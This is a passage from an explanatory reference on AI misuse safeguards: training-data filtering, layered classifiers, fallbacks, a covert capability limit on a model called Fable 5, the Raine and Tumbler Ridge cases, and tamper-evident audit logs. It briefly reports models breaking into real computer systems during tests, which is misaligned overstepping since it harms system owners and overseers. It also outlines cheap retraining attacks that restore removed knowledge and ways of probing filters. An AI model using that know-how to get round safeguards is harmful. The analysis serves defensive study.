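Another approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with biology related to weapons, on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They filtered the data in two stages, much as some chatbot filters do. A word list cleared about 92% of the documents, and a small classifier checked the rest. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

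The models lost much of the targeted knowledge, and their scores on unrelated tests didn't noticeably fall. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the researchers had removed. That was more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after the main training could withstand.

Even so, retraining is cheap. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run costs about $50 in computer time. In their own experiment, they removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences, then restored the largest model's lost ability for about $80. The low figure for the language models doesn't mean that removing data protects less well than trained refusal, since the Llama 2 model was ten times larger. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the attacker's main difficulty would be getting good training material. The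 collection they used, together with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to make. Their argument is reasonable for specialist weapons knowledge, but it applies less well to viral proteins, whose sequences are in public databases.

Later methods work better because they remove individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford tested this using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents was less effective, leaving the model about as good as one trained with one-thirtieth of the computation. For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing tokens also did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology.

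In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by actively suppressing medical knowledge during training. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as after data removal alone. If the same ratio applied to the $50 attack, it would cost about $1,000, which many individuals could still afford. This estimate is rough because the two experiments used different models and subjects.

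| | Separate filter | Trained refusal | Removing training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | Some computation on every request | Extra training for each model | Little extra computation, but only when training from scratch |
| Speed of change | Days to weeks | More training, then new tests of the whole model | Has to wait for the next full training run |
| Collateral loss | Blocks some harmless requests, but the operator can lift it for chosen users | Refuses some harmless requests | May remove useful knowledge for everyone |
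| Survival in an open model | None, if the user deletes it | Poor | Better, but further training can restore the knowledge |

The main drawback of removing training data is that the model must be trained from scratch. Filters on requests and answers, by contrast, need neither large datasets nor access to the training process, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists high costs, errors and damage to data quality among the difficulties of screening training data, and finds that removal seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

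Leaving knowledge out of a model also affects people who need it for good reasons. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) objects that the same facts can be dangerous in the wrong hands and valuable to legitimate science. Anthropic can offer Mythos to a vaccine laboratory by relaxing a filter, but it couldn't do that with a model that had never learned virology. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a partial solution, which is to let trusted users' models look up the missing documents. Maiwald and colleagues describe another, which is to concentrate the dangerous knowledge in a small part of the weights during training. The developer can then remove that part from the public version and keep it in the version for trusted users.

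For a closed model, a filter is the better first choice, because the company can correct the filter's mistakes within weeks and relax it for people with a good reason. For an open model, removing training data is the most durable of the three options, though it mostly just delays misuse.

### When a second layer helps

Every safeguard has gaps, so companies combine several and hope that the gaps fall in different places. O'Brien and colleagues found some evidence for this when they combined data removal with circuit breaking, a form of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a dangerous subject. A model without the dangerous knowledge could still answer questions about it when given a text that contained the answers, but circuit breaking largely prevented this. Further training undid circuit breaking much more easily than data removal. Every combination of safeguards failed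 when the researchers used both further training and a text containing the answers.

Neither of those safeguards is a separate filter. The break-ins during Anthropic's tests are more direct evidence, although from only a few cases. Safety training failed partly because the models acted on a prompt that wrongly described the environment as a simulation. A classifier that flags any attempt to break into a computer, simulated or real, could have caught the mistake, but nobody has rerun the incidents with the filters on to check.

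How much a second layer adds depends on how often it misses the same attempts as the first:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose a filter and a model's trained refusals each miss 10% of harmful requests. Of 1,000 harmful requests, 100 get past the first layer. If the two layers' errors are independent, the second layer misses 10% of those, so 10 get past both. If the two layers miss exactly the same requests, the second layer stops none of the 100.

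Real layers probably fall somewhere in between, because some attackers are better than others. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 requests come from ordinary users and 100 from skilled attackers. Each layer misses 2% of the ordinary requests and 82% of the skilled ones, so each still misses 10% overall. Suppose also that the errors are independent within each group. The number that pass both layers is then

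900 × 0.02² + 100 × 0.82² ≈ 68

That is nearly seven times the 10 predicted by multiplying the two miss rates, and skilled attackers account for almost all of it. (All these numbers are invented.) A company that tests each layer on ordinary requests and multiplies the results will therefore overestimate its protection against the people it most needs to stop.

For false alarms, however, it is better if the two layers make the same errors. If each layer wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests and the errors are independent, together they block about 0.2%. If they wrongly block the same requests, the total stays at 0.1%. Ideally, the second layer would make the same false alarms as the first but miss different attacks, which is difficult to arrange.

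Layers are more likely to miss the same attacks when the same company trains them on similar examples and under the same policy. A second text classifier may add less than a safeguard that uses different information, such as a check on who the user is. As one of its layers for Fable 5, Anthropic also reviews past use for patterns of misuse. This can reveal an attack spread over many harmless-looking requests that each passed the filter.

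## What happens after a flag

A company that adds more layers of protection gets more flags, and it has to decide what to do about each one. A classifier only returns a score. The company chooses the response separately and can change it without retraining the classifier. That choice largely determines how much harm each mistake does.

The simplest response to a flag is to block the request, which leaves both harmless and dangerous users without an answer. The next table compares blocking with six other responses.

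| Response | Mistakes it makes cheaper | Mistakes it makes costlier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop mid-answer | False alarms about odd-sounding requests, because the answer itself can clear them | Late flags, because the user keeps whatever has already appeared |
| Fall back to another model | False positives, because the user still gets an answer | Correct flags, if the weaker model knows enough to help an attacker |
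| Warn or offer help | False positives, which cost the user a moment's reading | Correct flags on people who ignore the message |
| Send to a human reviewer | False positives that the reviewer corrects before anything else happens | False positives that expose a private conversation, and urgent cases that wait in a queue |
| Suspend the account | Misses, because the user can't simply keep trying | False positives, which can cost people their work and their access |
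| Tell the authorities | Misses of later warning signs, because police can look beyond the chatbot | False positives, which can bring police to an innocent person's door |

Operators can combine these responses and give each its own threshold. As with blocking, a response is worth making when p, the chance that the flag is correct, is above A / (A + B), where A is the harm the response does if the flag is wrong and B is the good it does if the flag is correct. Suppose, for illustration, that showing a helpline number does 99 times as much good to someone in danger as it does harm to someone who isn't, and that closing an account does as much harm when the flag is wrong as it does good when the flag is correct. The service should then show the helpline number when p is above 1% and close the account only when p is above 50%. If p is 10%, the user would see the helpline number and keep the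 account.

### What a fallback costs the user

According to Fable 5's system card, Anthropic's apps automatically switched flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and showed users the switch. Developers using the API instead received a refusal that included a reason category, unless they had turned on fallback.

One false alarm early in a long task can deprive the user of the stronger model for the rest of it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, stored memories and web search results, so a page the user never opened can trigger a fallback. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Even then, the flagged text is still in the conversation and may trigger another fallback. If users turn off automatic switching, a flag pauses the conversation instead,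 and they can edit the message and try again.

### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

Users could object to these fallbacks because Anthropic told them when one happened. At launch, it gave no such notice for a fourth subject, the development of frontier (the most advanced) AI models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay written the day after the release, quotes the original system card on this policy. Fable 5 would still answer requests for help with work such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models, but Anthropic would make it less effective. Anthropic could do this by altering the prompt, adding numbers to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction, or attaching a small set of extra weights.

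Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but the people it most wanted to stop were the most willing to break those terms.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those few organisations could still be large. If they sent all the affected traffic and their usage was average, the safeguard would have weakened at least 30% of their requests. The true share may have been lower, since AI developers probably use the model more than most customers do.

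Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and backed down within a day over covert limits on its capabilities. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes a company spokesperson who apologised and called the decision the wrong tradeoff. On 11 June Anthropic revised the system card to describe a visible fallback to an Opus model. In a longer statement, reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company told users, "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place".

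Anthropic made a serious argument that a hidden safeguard is harder to probe and so can be narrower. Automated attacks on filters often make many attempts and use each verdict to guide the next. A fallback notice gives the attacker a clear verdict, but someone who receives a quietly weakened answer has to work out whether the model could have done better, which may take an expert or an experiment. Anthropic also wanted to release the model quickly, and making a visible safeguard robust takes time. The spokesperson warned that the reversal might also mean more false positives for users while the company refined its classifiers.

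A hidden false positive does more harm than a visible one. An engineer who sees a fallback notice can check the answer or use another tool. Without a notice, the engineer may build on deliberately poor advice for weeks, and can't appeal because they don't know a decision was made. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* adds that Anthropic would lose the complaints that had helped it improve earlier classifiers, and could broaden the hidden safeguard without outsiders noticing. After the reversal, a reader of the essay described being moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The answer was good enough that the reader would not have detected the switch without the notice.

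Distrust also spreads to people the safeguard never affects. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that he could not trust the model in his own field, building models, because he could not tell whether his requests were among the 0.03%.

The essay also asks why, if hiding works so well, Anthropic didn't hide its cybersecurity filter, which guards against a more obvious danger. One good reason not to is that a hidden filter could mislead defenders. A hospital's security team that asked for a vulnerability search and got a deliberately poor one might conclude that its systems were safe. The same problem arises in AI development, because researchers who look for dangerous behaviour in models also rely on coding assistants.

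Later evidence suggests that Anthropic could get a precise filter without secrecy. Its help page lists frontier AI development among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, though it gives no figures. According to the page, Anthropic also charges for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before the model has produced any output, which is another way to discourage probing. Wrongly flagged users pay too, which is unfair, but at least they know what happened. A notice can also name the category without showing attackers the score or the words that caused the flag.

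Goldman quotes Jeremy Howard, the head of the research group Fast AI, who complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering others. Telling users about the restriction doesn't answer his objection, which is to the restriction itself.

### What outside testers could measure

Even visible fallbacks made Fable 5 hard to test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, gathers the fallback and refusal rates that independent testers reported. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the rate was about 35%. Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful work, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. These rates are compatible with Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions,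 because the tests contain far more science than ordinary conversations.

Testers then had to choose how to score tasks that Fable 5 hadn't finished, and Vals AI used two methods. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. The 37.6-point difference is the share of questions that the filter flagged and Opus then answered correctly, so the filter must have flagged at least that share of the test. On Vals AI's overall index, the same change in scoring lowered the result by only 0.22 points, from 75.14% to 74.92%.

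On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% for those diverted to Opus 4.8. That gap doesn't isolate the filter's effect, since the diverted tasks covered different subjects and may have been harder.

Testers could separate the two models' work because Claude Code logged each switch. The log was separate from the answer, so they had to search for it. The hidden safeguard would have left no record for them to find, so a test of AI engineering would have scored a deliberately weakened model as Fable 5, and outsiders could not have corrected for it. They would probably have underestimated the ability that worried Anthropic, unless the company gave them a version without the safeguard.

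The Batch points out that a score without classifiers describes a product the public can't use, while a score with them may go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts them. Testers can publish both scores where possible, along with the test date. Separately, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, declined to run its private test because Anthropic would have kept the questions for 30 days.

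### Self-harm and the Raine lawsuit

Refusing to answer is a fairly complete response to a request for weapons instructions, but a much poorer one to a user who is thinking about suicide, because that user is still in danger after the conversation ends.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, and his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in August. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, with 181 scoring above 50% and 23 above 90%. They also allege that flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. According to the complaint, OpenAI could have stopped the conversations or sent them to a human reviewer, but its systems never stopped any.

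If these allegations are correct, changing the threshold would have made little difference. A threshold of 0.5 would still have produced 181 flags, and one of 0.9 would have produced 23, which is more than enough to justify human review. The family also alleges a false negative, in which the last photograph Adam uploaded, showing preparations for his death, scored 0% for self-harm.

A rule that counts each user's flags could have caught the rise in earlier messages even if the classifier misread the photograph. It would also pick out novelists and people who write openly about depression they are already being treated for. The rule is therefore better suited to prompting an offer of help or a review by trained staff, which do little harm when it is wrong, than to closing an account.

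In a court filing that November, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, Insurance Journal (2025) reports. The company said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. PC Gamer reports that OpenAI also pointed to its terms of use, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

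Both sides' numbers can be right, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times while 377 flags lead to no other action. According to the family's account in Fortune (2025), ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. Neither count shows whether a different response would have saved him. The argument from the terms of use may matter in court, but it is a poor defence of the safeguards, because the people most likely to break a rule against self-harm are the ones who need protecting.

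On the day the family sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*. The complaint quotes its admission that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, as parts of the model's safety training degrade. A separate classifier can score the 500th message as reliably as the first, but this helps only if a high score leads to action. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced updates intended to help the chatbot detect subtle signs of risk that emerge over time.

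### Violence and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

People did review the Tumbler Ridge shooter's flagged account. On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then killed herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 others were injured.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI said its automated system had detected her account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken its usage policies and whether to tell the police. The company closed the account but did not refer her to the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". By OpenAI's account, its detection, review and suspension all worked as intended.

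Suspending the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account did not keep her off ChatGPT. CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the second account only after police had named her. A ban can leave a company knowing less about a user than before, because it can no longer watch the closed account and may not recognise a new one. A ban also does not warn anyone outside the company.

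British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September over the failure to notify authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that company leaders overruled them, according to *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays the Guardian's coverage. This allegation, which is not a court finding, is based on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. If it is true, OpenAI needed a rule about who decides when staff disagree, rather than a better classifier or a more alert reviewer.

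Outsiders have struggled to judge whether the reviewers missed something. The province's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to share the chat history with the government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Global News' *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter* describes a 90-page lawsuit that sets out some of the conversations. Violent stories alone are weak evidence of a plan, since many harmless people write them, but they are stronger evidence alongside questions about real people, places or weapons.

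OpenAI also said in its letter that it had loosened its rule for police referrals "several months ago", on the advice of mental-health, behavioural and law-enforcement experts. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* quotes the company as saying that, under the new rule, it would refer the shooter's account to police if it discovered it now. OpenAI did not tell Global News exactly when it had made the change. If the new rule was in place before February, reviewing old cases might have led to a referral before the attack.

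The minister later said that Altman had agreed to apply the new standard to previously flagged cases. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that OpenAI did not specifically confirm this. Reviewing those cases would be a good use of reviewers' time, since the filter has already identified the accounts.

### The cost of telling the police more often

A conversation about violence is much harder to judge than a sexual image of a child, because the image is usually a crime in itself, while the conversation is mostly evidence of what someone might do later. In its August 2025 post, OpenAI said it might refer cases to the police if they involved an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but that it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy.

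A looser standard would catch more attackers but also report many more people who would never hurt anyone. Suppose that reviewers read 100,000 accounts a year that a filter has flagged for violence, and that ten of the users will go on to attack someone. A strict rule reports 500 accounts, including five of the ten. A looser rule reports 10,000, including eight. The looser rule reports three more attackers at the price of 9,500 more reports, or nearly 3,200 for each. If each report took an officer ten hours, the extra work would occupy about 55 officers for a year, and they might still fail to stop the three attacks. (All these numbers are invented.)

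Mistaken reports also harm the people reported. A police visit can frighten anyone, and can become dangerous if the person is in a mental-health crisis. These mistakes may affect some groups more than others, as the false positives of moderation services do. Fear of being reported could also make detection worse, because a chatbot has fewer chances to detect danger or offer help when people hide their thoughts from it.

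Futurism collected angry reactions to OpenAI's referral policy, including a public defender's worry that lawyers who use AI could lose confidentiality. It also noted that Altman had called for ChatGPT conversations to have the privacy people expect from a therapist, lawyer or doctor. Many places allow or require therapists to disclose a serious threat, so that comparison supports privacy with a narrow exception better than complete secrecy.

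Some Canadian critics object to making companies report users to the police. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* quotes Sharon Polsky of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, who asks how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state". The law professor Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues for openness about companies' safety practices instead of more reports. Openness alone would not have warned anyone in Tumbler Ridge, but nobody can judge whether a looser reporting rule would do more good than harm without knowing how many accounts a company reviews, how many it reports and how often the police find a real threat.

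These objections apply much more strongly to reporting everyone a classifier flags than to reporting an account like the Tumbler Ridge shooter's, which reviewers had read and the company had closed. If staff did recommend a referral, sending such disputed cases to an independent specialist would probably add few reports. Companies can also contact someone other than the police. BetaKit reports that the measures the minister described include directing people in distress to local support services. By the rule at the start of this section, a company can offer this help at a much lower threshold, because an unneeded offer does far less harm than an unneeded police visit.

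## What an audit trail records and what it can prove

OpenAI did not say exactly when it loosened its rule for referring users to the police, so outsiders can't tell which rule was in force in the months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. A good audit trail would quickly show which one applied.

An audit trail has to let other people check a filter's decisions, which takes more than a dated list of events. One of the definitions of *audit trail* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, requires a record "sufficient to enable the reconstruction and examination of the sequence of events". NIST defines an *audit log* more broadly, as any chronological record of system activities. A list of dated lines that each read "request blocked" would be an audit log, but nobody could use it to work out why the filter blocked a particular request.

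Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, add that later changes to the record must be detectable and that the record must cover people's decisions as well as the software's, such as who approved a new setting and on what conditions. They imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank needs to know which model, prompt and filter settings were in use that day and who had approved them. In many companies, those facts are scattered across configuration files and emails.

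### Logs, reports and watermarks

An ordinary system log helps engineers keep a service running. It may record that a classifier answered in 26 milliseconds without an error, but leave out the classifier's verdict.

A company writes an incident report after something has gone wrong, and chooses what to include. Anthropic's account of its models breaking into real systems during tests covers six runs, which the company could find only because it had kept records of all 141,006 runs.

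A transparency report gives totals for a period, such as the number of posts a platform removed. Readers can't trace a total back to individual decisions. In the European Union, large platforms publish such reports and send a statement of reasons for each moderation decision to a public database, so researchers can compare the two. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) found that Pinterest, YouTube and LinkedIn reported far more automated moderation in their totals than in their individual statements. X's reports indicated some automation while its statements recorded none, according to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025). Either one of the sources is wrong or they count different things, and finding out which would require the platforms' internal records.

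The individual statements are closer to an audit trail. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), which examined the format's 35 fields, notes that every published statement includes the platform's name and whether the decision was automated. But the database has to exclude personal data, which limits how fully an outsider can reconstruct a case.

A watermark identifies a picture or text as machine-made, but it doesn't show which filters checked the content or what scores they gave. When a filter blocks a request before generation, there is nothing to watermark, so watermarks can't provide evidence of refusals.

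### The fields of an entry

A US federal baseline, reproduced in Tarleton State University's *AU-3*, requires an audit record to include six things: the type of event, the time, the place, the source, the outcome and the identity of whoever or whatever was involved. An entry such as "09:32, server 4, filter blocked request 48213 from account 77" arguably covers all six, but it doesn't show why the filter blocked the request. To reconstruct the decision, an auditor also needs the numbers behind it and the versions of the rules and software that produced it.

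The next table shows an invented record of a teacher's question about storing pool chlorine.

| Field | Record | What an auditor can learn from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 14 October 2026, 09:32:07 UTC | What happened before and after |
| Request identifier | 48213 | Which request a complaint refers to |
| Main model | Chat 7.1 | Which model would have answered |
| Policy version | Chemicals 12 | Which rules applied |
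| Classifier version | C-31 | Which software gave the score |
| Score | 0.62 | How sure the classifier was |
| Threshold | 0.50 | Why that score led to a flag |
| Action | Blocked before generation | What the user received |
| Appeal | Filed 14 October, 10:05 | Whether the user objected |
| Reviewer | Reviewer 17, 15 October | Who checked the decision |
| Outcome | Harmless; block lifted | Whether the decision stood |

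The appeal and the review happen after the block, so if the operator may not edit old entries in the trail, it records both as new entries with the same request identifier.

Suppose the log entry for a blocked question about storing household chemicals omits the policy version, and on 20 October the operator rewrites the rules to allow such questions. An auditor who reads the entry in November can see that the current rules allow the question, but can't tell whether the old ones did. The cause of the block could be a bad classifier, which needs retraining, or a bad rule, which the operator has already fixed.

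The date alone may not identify the version of the filter. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* notes that the new biology classifier reached the company's apps and developer platform on 6 August 2026, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to follow. Until those services received it, the same biology question could have triggered a fallback on one service and not on another.

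Without the score, an auditor can't tell a borderline flag at 0.62 from one at 0.99, and the operator can't work out the effect of a different threshold. Raising it to 0.7 would have let the teacher's question through, but the operator needs stored scores to find out how many other flags would have disappeared and how many of those were correct. In the Raine case, the family's counts of high-scoring messages could not have come from a list of flags without scores.

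Operators also need to record changes to the filter itself. In the design by Ojewale and colleagues, an approval or a temporary exception gets its own entry, with the name of the person responsible, the reason and any limits. An auditor who notices a sudden fall in flags can then check whether someone raised the threshold that week.

### A chain of three entries

In a dispute with the operator, a record that the operator can quietly edit is weak evidence. A hash chain makes edits detectable. It uses cryptographic hashes, which, unlike the perceptual hashes used to match images, change unpredictably when anyone alters the input. Each entry's hash depends on the entry's contents x and on the hash before it:

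hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)

A toy version can be worked by hand. Each new hash is the last two digits of the sum of 7 times the previous hash and the score in hundredths, with a starting value of 11. The three invented requests from the start of this reference scored 0.03, 0.97 and 0.30. Later, someone changes the 0.97 to 0.47 to make it look as though the filter had no reason to act.

| Entry | Score | Original hash | Score after the edit | Recalculated hash |
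| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bleach | 3 | 80 | 3 | 80 |
| Restricted chemical | 97 | 57 | 47 | 7 |
| Vague request | 30 | 29 | 30 | 79 |

If the editor changes only the score, the second entry no longer matches its stored hash of 57. Correcting that hash to 7 breaks the link to the third entry, so the editor must also change that entry's hash from 29 to 79. The chain is then consistent again, so an auditor with no earlier record won't notice the edit, but one who wrote down 29 beforehand will.

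Real systems hash the whole entry with a function such as SHA-256. SHA-256 produces a 256-bit hash, so finding a different entry with the same hash is impractical.

The chain therefore protects the record only if people outside the operator's control hold copies of its hashes and check the record against them. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, treat the operator as completely untrusted and require it to publish a signed hash after every new entry. Auditors also have to compare the hashes they receive with each other. Otherwise, a dishonest operator could keep two histories and show them to different auditors.

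Checking a long chain is slow because the auditor has to recalculate every link. Crosby and Wallach use a tree instead. The software hashes each entry, then hashes those results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains at the top. Transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains that changing one record changes every hash above it. In a log of 80 million entries, each entry has about 27 levels above it. Crosby and Wallach's software could use 3 kilobytes of data to prove that an entry was in a log of that size, while a plain chain might need 800 megabytes.

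The processing load is a poor reason not to keep such a log. The prototype handled 10,500 entries a second on one processor core, with the signing done elsewhere. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's services, and recording one entry for each would average about 6,600 entries a second.

Anthropic says that each time a reviewer opens a stored conversation, the access goes into a "tamper-proof log" that reviewers can't suppress or modify. This guards against a dishonest reviewer. To check that the company itself hadn't altered the log, outsiders would need hashes of the log that the company couldn't replace.

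### Proofs that a system refused

Even an unbroken chain whose hashes are held by many parties does not prove that the log is complete, that the scores are correct, or that the policy is fair. The operator may have left events out, for instance by running a copy of the model that writes no log. The chain preserves a mistaken score of 0.03 just as it preserves a correct one. A service that blocked every criticism of a government could keep a complete and accurate record of doing so.

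Several recent proposals describe ways to prove that an AI system refused a request. The most detailed is *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft has no formal standing there. It cites the Grok case, in which outsiders could not verify what X's safeguards had refused.

Under this scheme, the service records an attempt as soon as a request arrives, before any safety check. It stores a hash of the prompt and never the prompt itself. Later it records one outcome for that attempt: a refusal, a generation or an error. An independent log service issues a receipt for each record. Auditors then check that

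attempts = refusals + generations + errors

Suppose a service logs 1,000 attempts, 60 refusals, 930 generations and 10 errors. If it deletes 50 of the generations, the outcomes add up to only 950, and the gap is obvious. If it also deletes the 50 matching attempts, the totals match again, and the auditor has to rely on the log service's own record to notice. If it never logged those 50 requests, the scheme cannot reveal them. Kamimura acknowledges both problems. In an earlier version, Kamimura claimed that recording attempts first "prevents" selective logging, but the claim in the October 2026 version is only that it makes some omissions detectable.

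The scheme also makes it hard to reconstruct why a request was refused. The model, the policy and the score are optional fields, and there is no standard field for the threshold or the classifier version. A refusal record can therefore meet every requirement in the draft and still leave an auditor unable to explain the refusal. The scheme has no separate outcome for a fallback or for an answer that the service stopped halfway. Because the log contains only a hash of the prompt, an auditor can't judge whether the refusal was right unless someone else kept the exact text.

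These records probably would not have exposed the failure at X much sooner, because Grok's harmful pictures would have appeared as ordinary generations. Ofcom could have used the records to see that refusals were rare, but not to identify which pictures Grok should have refused to generate. Kamimura knows of no outside implementation of the scheme, and no regulator, court or auditor has yet accepted evidence in this format.

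A second draft, *Refusal Transparency* (2026), covers AI agents and records tests instead of live requests. Each signed record describes an attempted attack, the rule that should stop it, and whether the system refused. This comes closer to showing that a safeguard works, at least against the listed attacks. But in the draft's sample record, the attestation field is set to "self", meaning the operator vouches for its own test. A signature can't show that the system customers use would have behaved the same way.

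In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) use hardware to prove only that a particular filter ran before a particular answer. The operator runs a published filter inside a sealed part of a processor. The hardware computes a hash of the program and signs it together with a hash of the request and the answer. Anyone can then compute the same hashes and compare them with the signed ones. The researchers altered the filter's code in 10 trials, the signed document in 100 and the answer in another 100, and the check caught every change.

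Running the filter in a sealed environment reduces the need to trust the operator, although users still have to trust the maker of the hardware or the cloud company that runs it. The filter has to be public, which rules out the private classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI use. The sealed environment made answers and filter checks 25% to 38% slower, and the rented machine cost 18.5 times as much as a basic one.

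The proof also doesn't show how well the filter works. In Jin and colleagues' own test, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content, so a user could hold a valid proof for an answer that the filter had wrongly passed. The researchers warn against advertising the method as proof of safety. It suits a user who wants assurance about a stranger's chatbot, but it does less to stop deliberate misuse, because someone who wants a forbidden answer has no reason to ask for the proof.

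### Looking for what the filter missed

A trail with flags and review outcomes is enough to count false positives. In the earlier example of a million exchanges, the filter flagged 1,095, and a team that read every flagged exchange would find that 1,000 were harmless. The team would learn nothing about the harmful exchanges that the filter had passed.

Companies sometimes publish figures that hide how much their filters miss. Meta reported in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems had found more than 97% before any user complained. It also acknowledged that this rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". If a filter found 97 of 100 removed posts, its rate would be 97% whether ten or ten thousand other hateful posts stayed up.

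To estimate how many harmful exchanges the filter misses, people have to read a random sample of what it passed. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 of the roughly one million unflagged exchanges and find two harmful ones. The best estimate is 200 misses per million, but because it is based on only two cases, the exact 95% confidence interval is wide, from 24 to 722 per million.

If the flags included 95 harmful exchanges, the filter's estimated recall is

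95 / (95 + 200) ≈ 32%

Recall would be 80% with 24 misses and 12% with 722, so after reading 10,000 conversations, the operator still doesn't know whether the filter catches most harmful exchanges or few of them.

A sample with no harmful exchanges wouldn't settle the matter either. If the filter had missed only five harmful exchanges in the million, a sample of 10,000 would contain none of them about 95% of the time. By the 3/n rule used earlier for failed attacks, the operator could then conclude only that the filter had probably missed no more than about 300. Even if the filter's true recall was 95%, the operator could say only that it was probably above 24%.

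The same difficulty arises in real checks. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) describes reviewers reading 4,800 conversations that a language model had rated non-toxic and a second check had left unflagged. Four were toxic, a rate of 0.083%, with an uncertainty range of 0.023% to 0.213%. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), clinicians checked a random sample of 600 from 20,000 conversations with a mental-health chatbot for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, without seeing the filter's verdicts. Even if such a sample contains no missed cases, the full set could contain up to 100.

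A larger sample narrows the range of plausible rates. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) used about 700,000 real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from two weeks in March 2026, to study unwanted behaviour. If the true rate were 200 per million, a sample that size would contain about 140 harmful exchanges, and the range would narrow to roughly 168 to 236 per million. Few companies could pay people to read that many conversations, so a model would have to do most of the labelling.

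### Choosing what to read

Stored scores let reviewers concentrate on the riskiest traffic. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a method used at Pinterest that samples posts more often when they have high risk scores or many views. The method then weights each sampled post to correct for the uneven chances of selection. In three policy areas, its samples had 6 to 11 times the rate of violations found when sampling by views alone.

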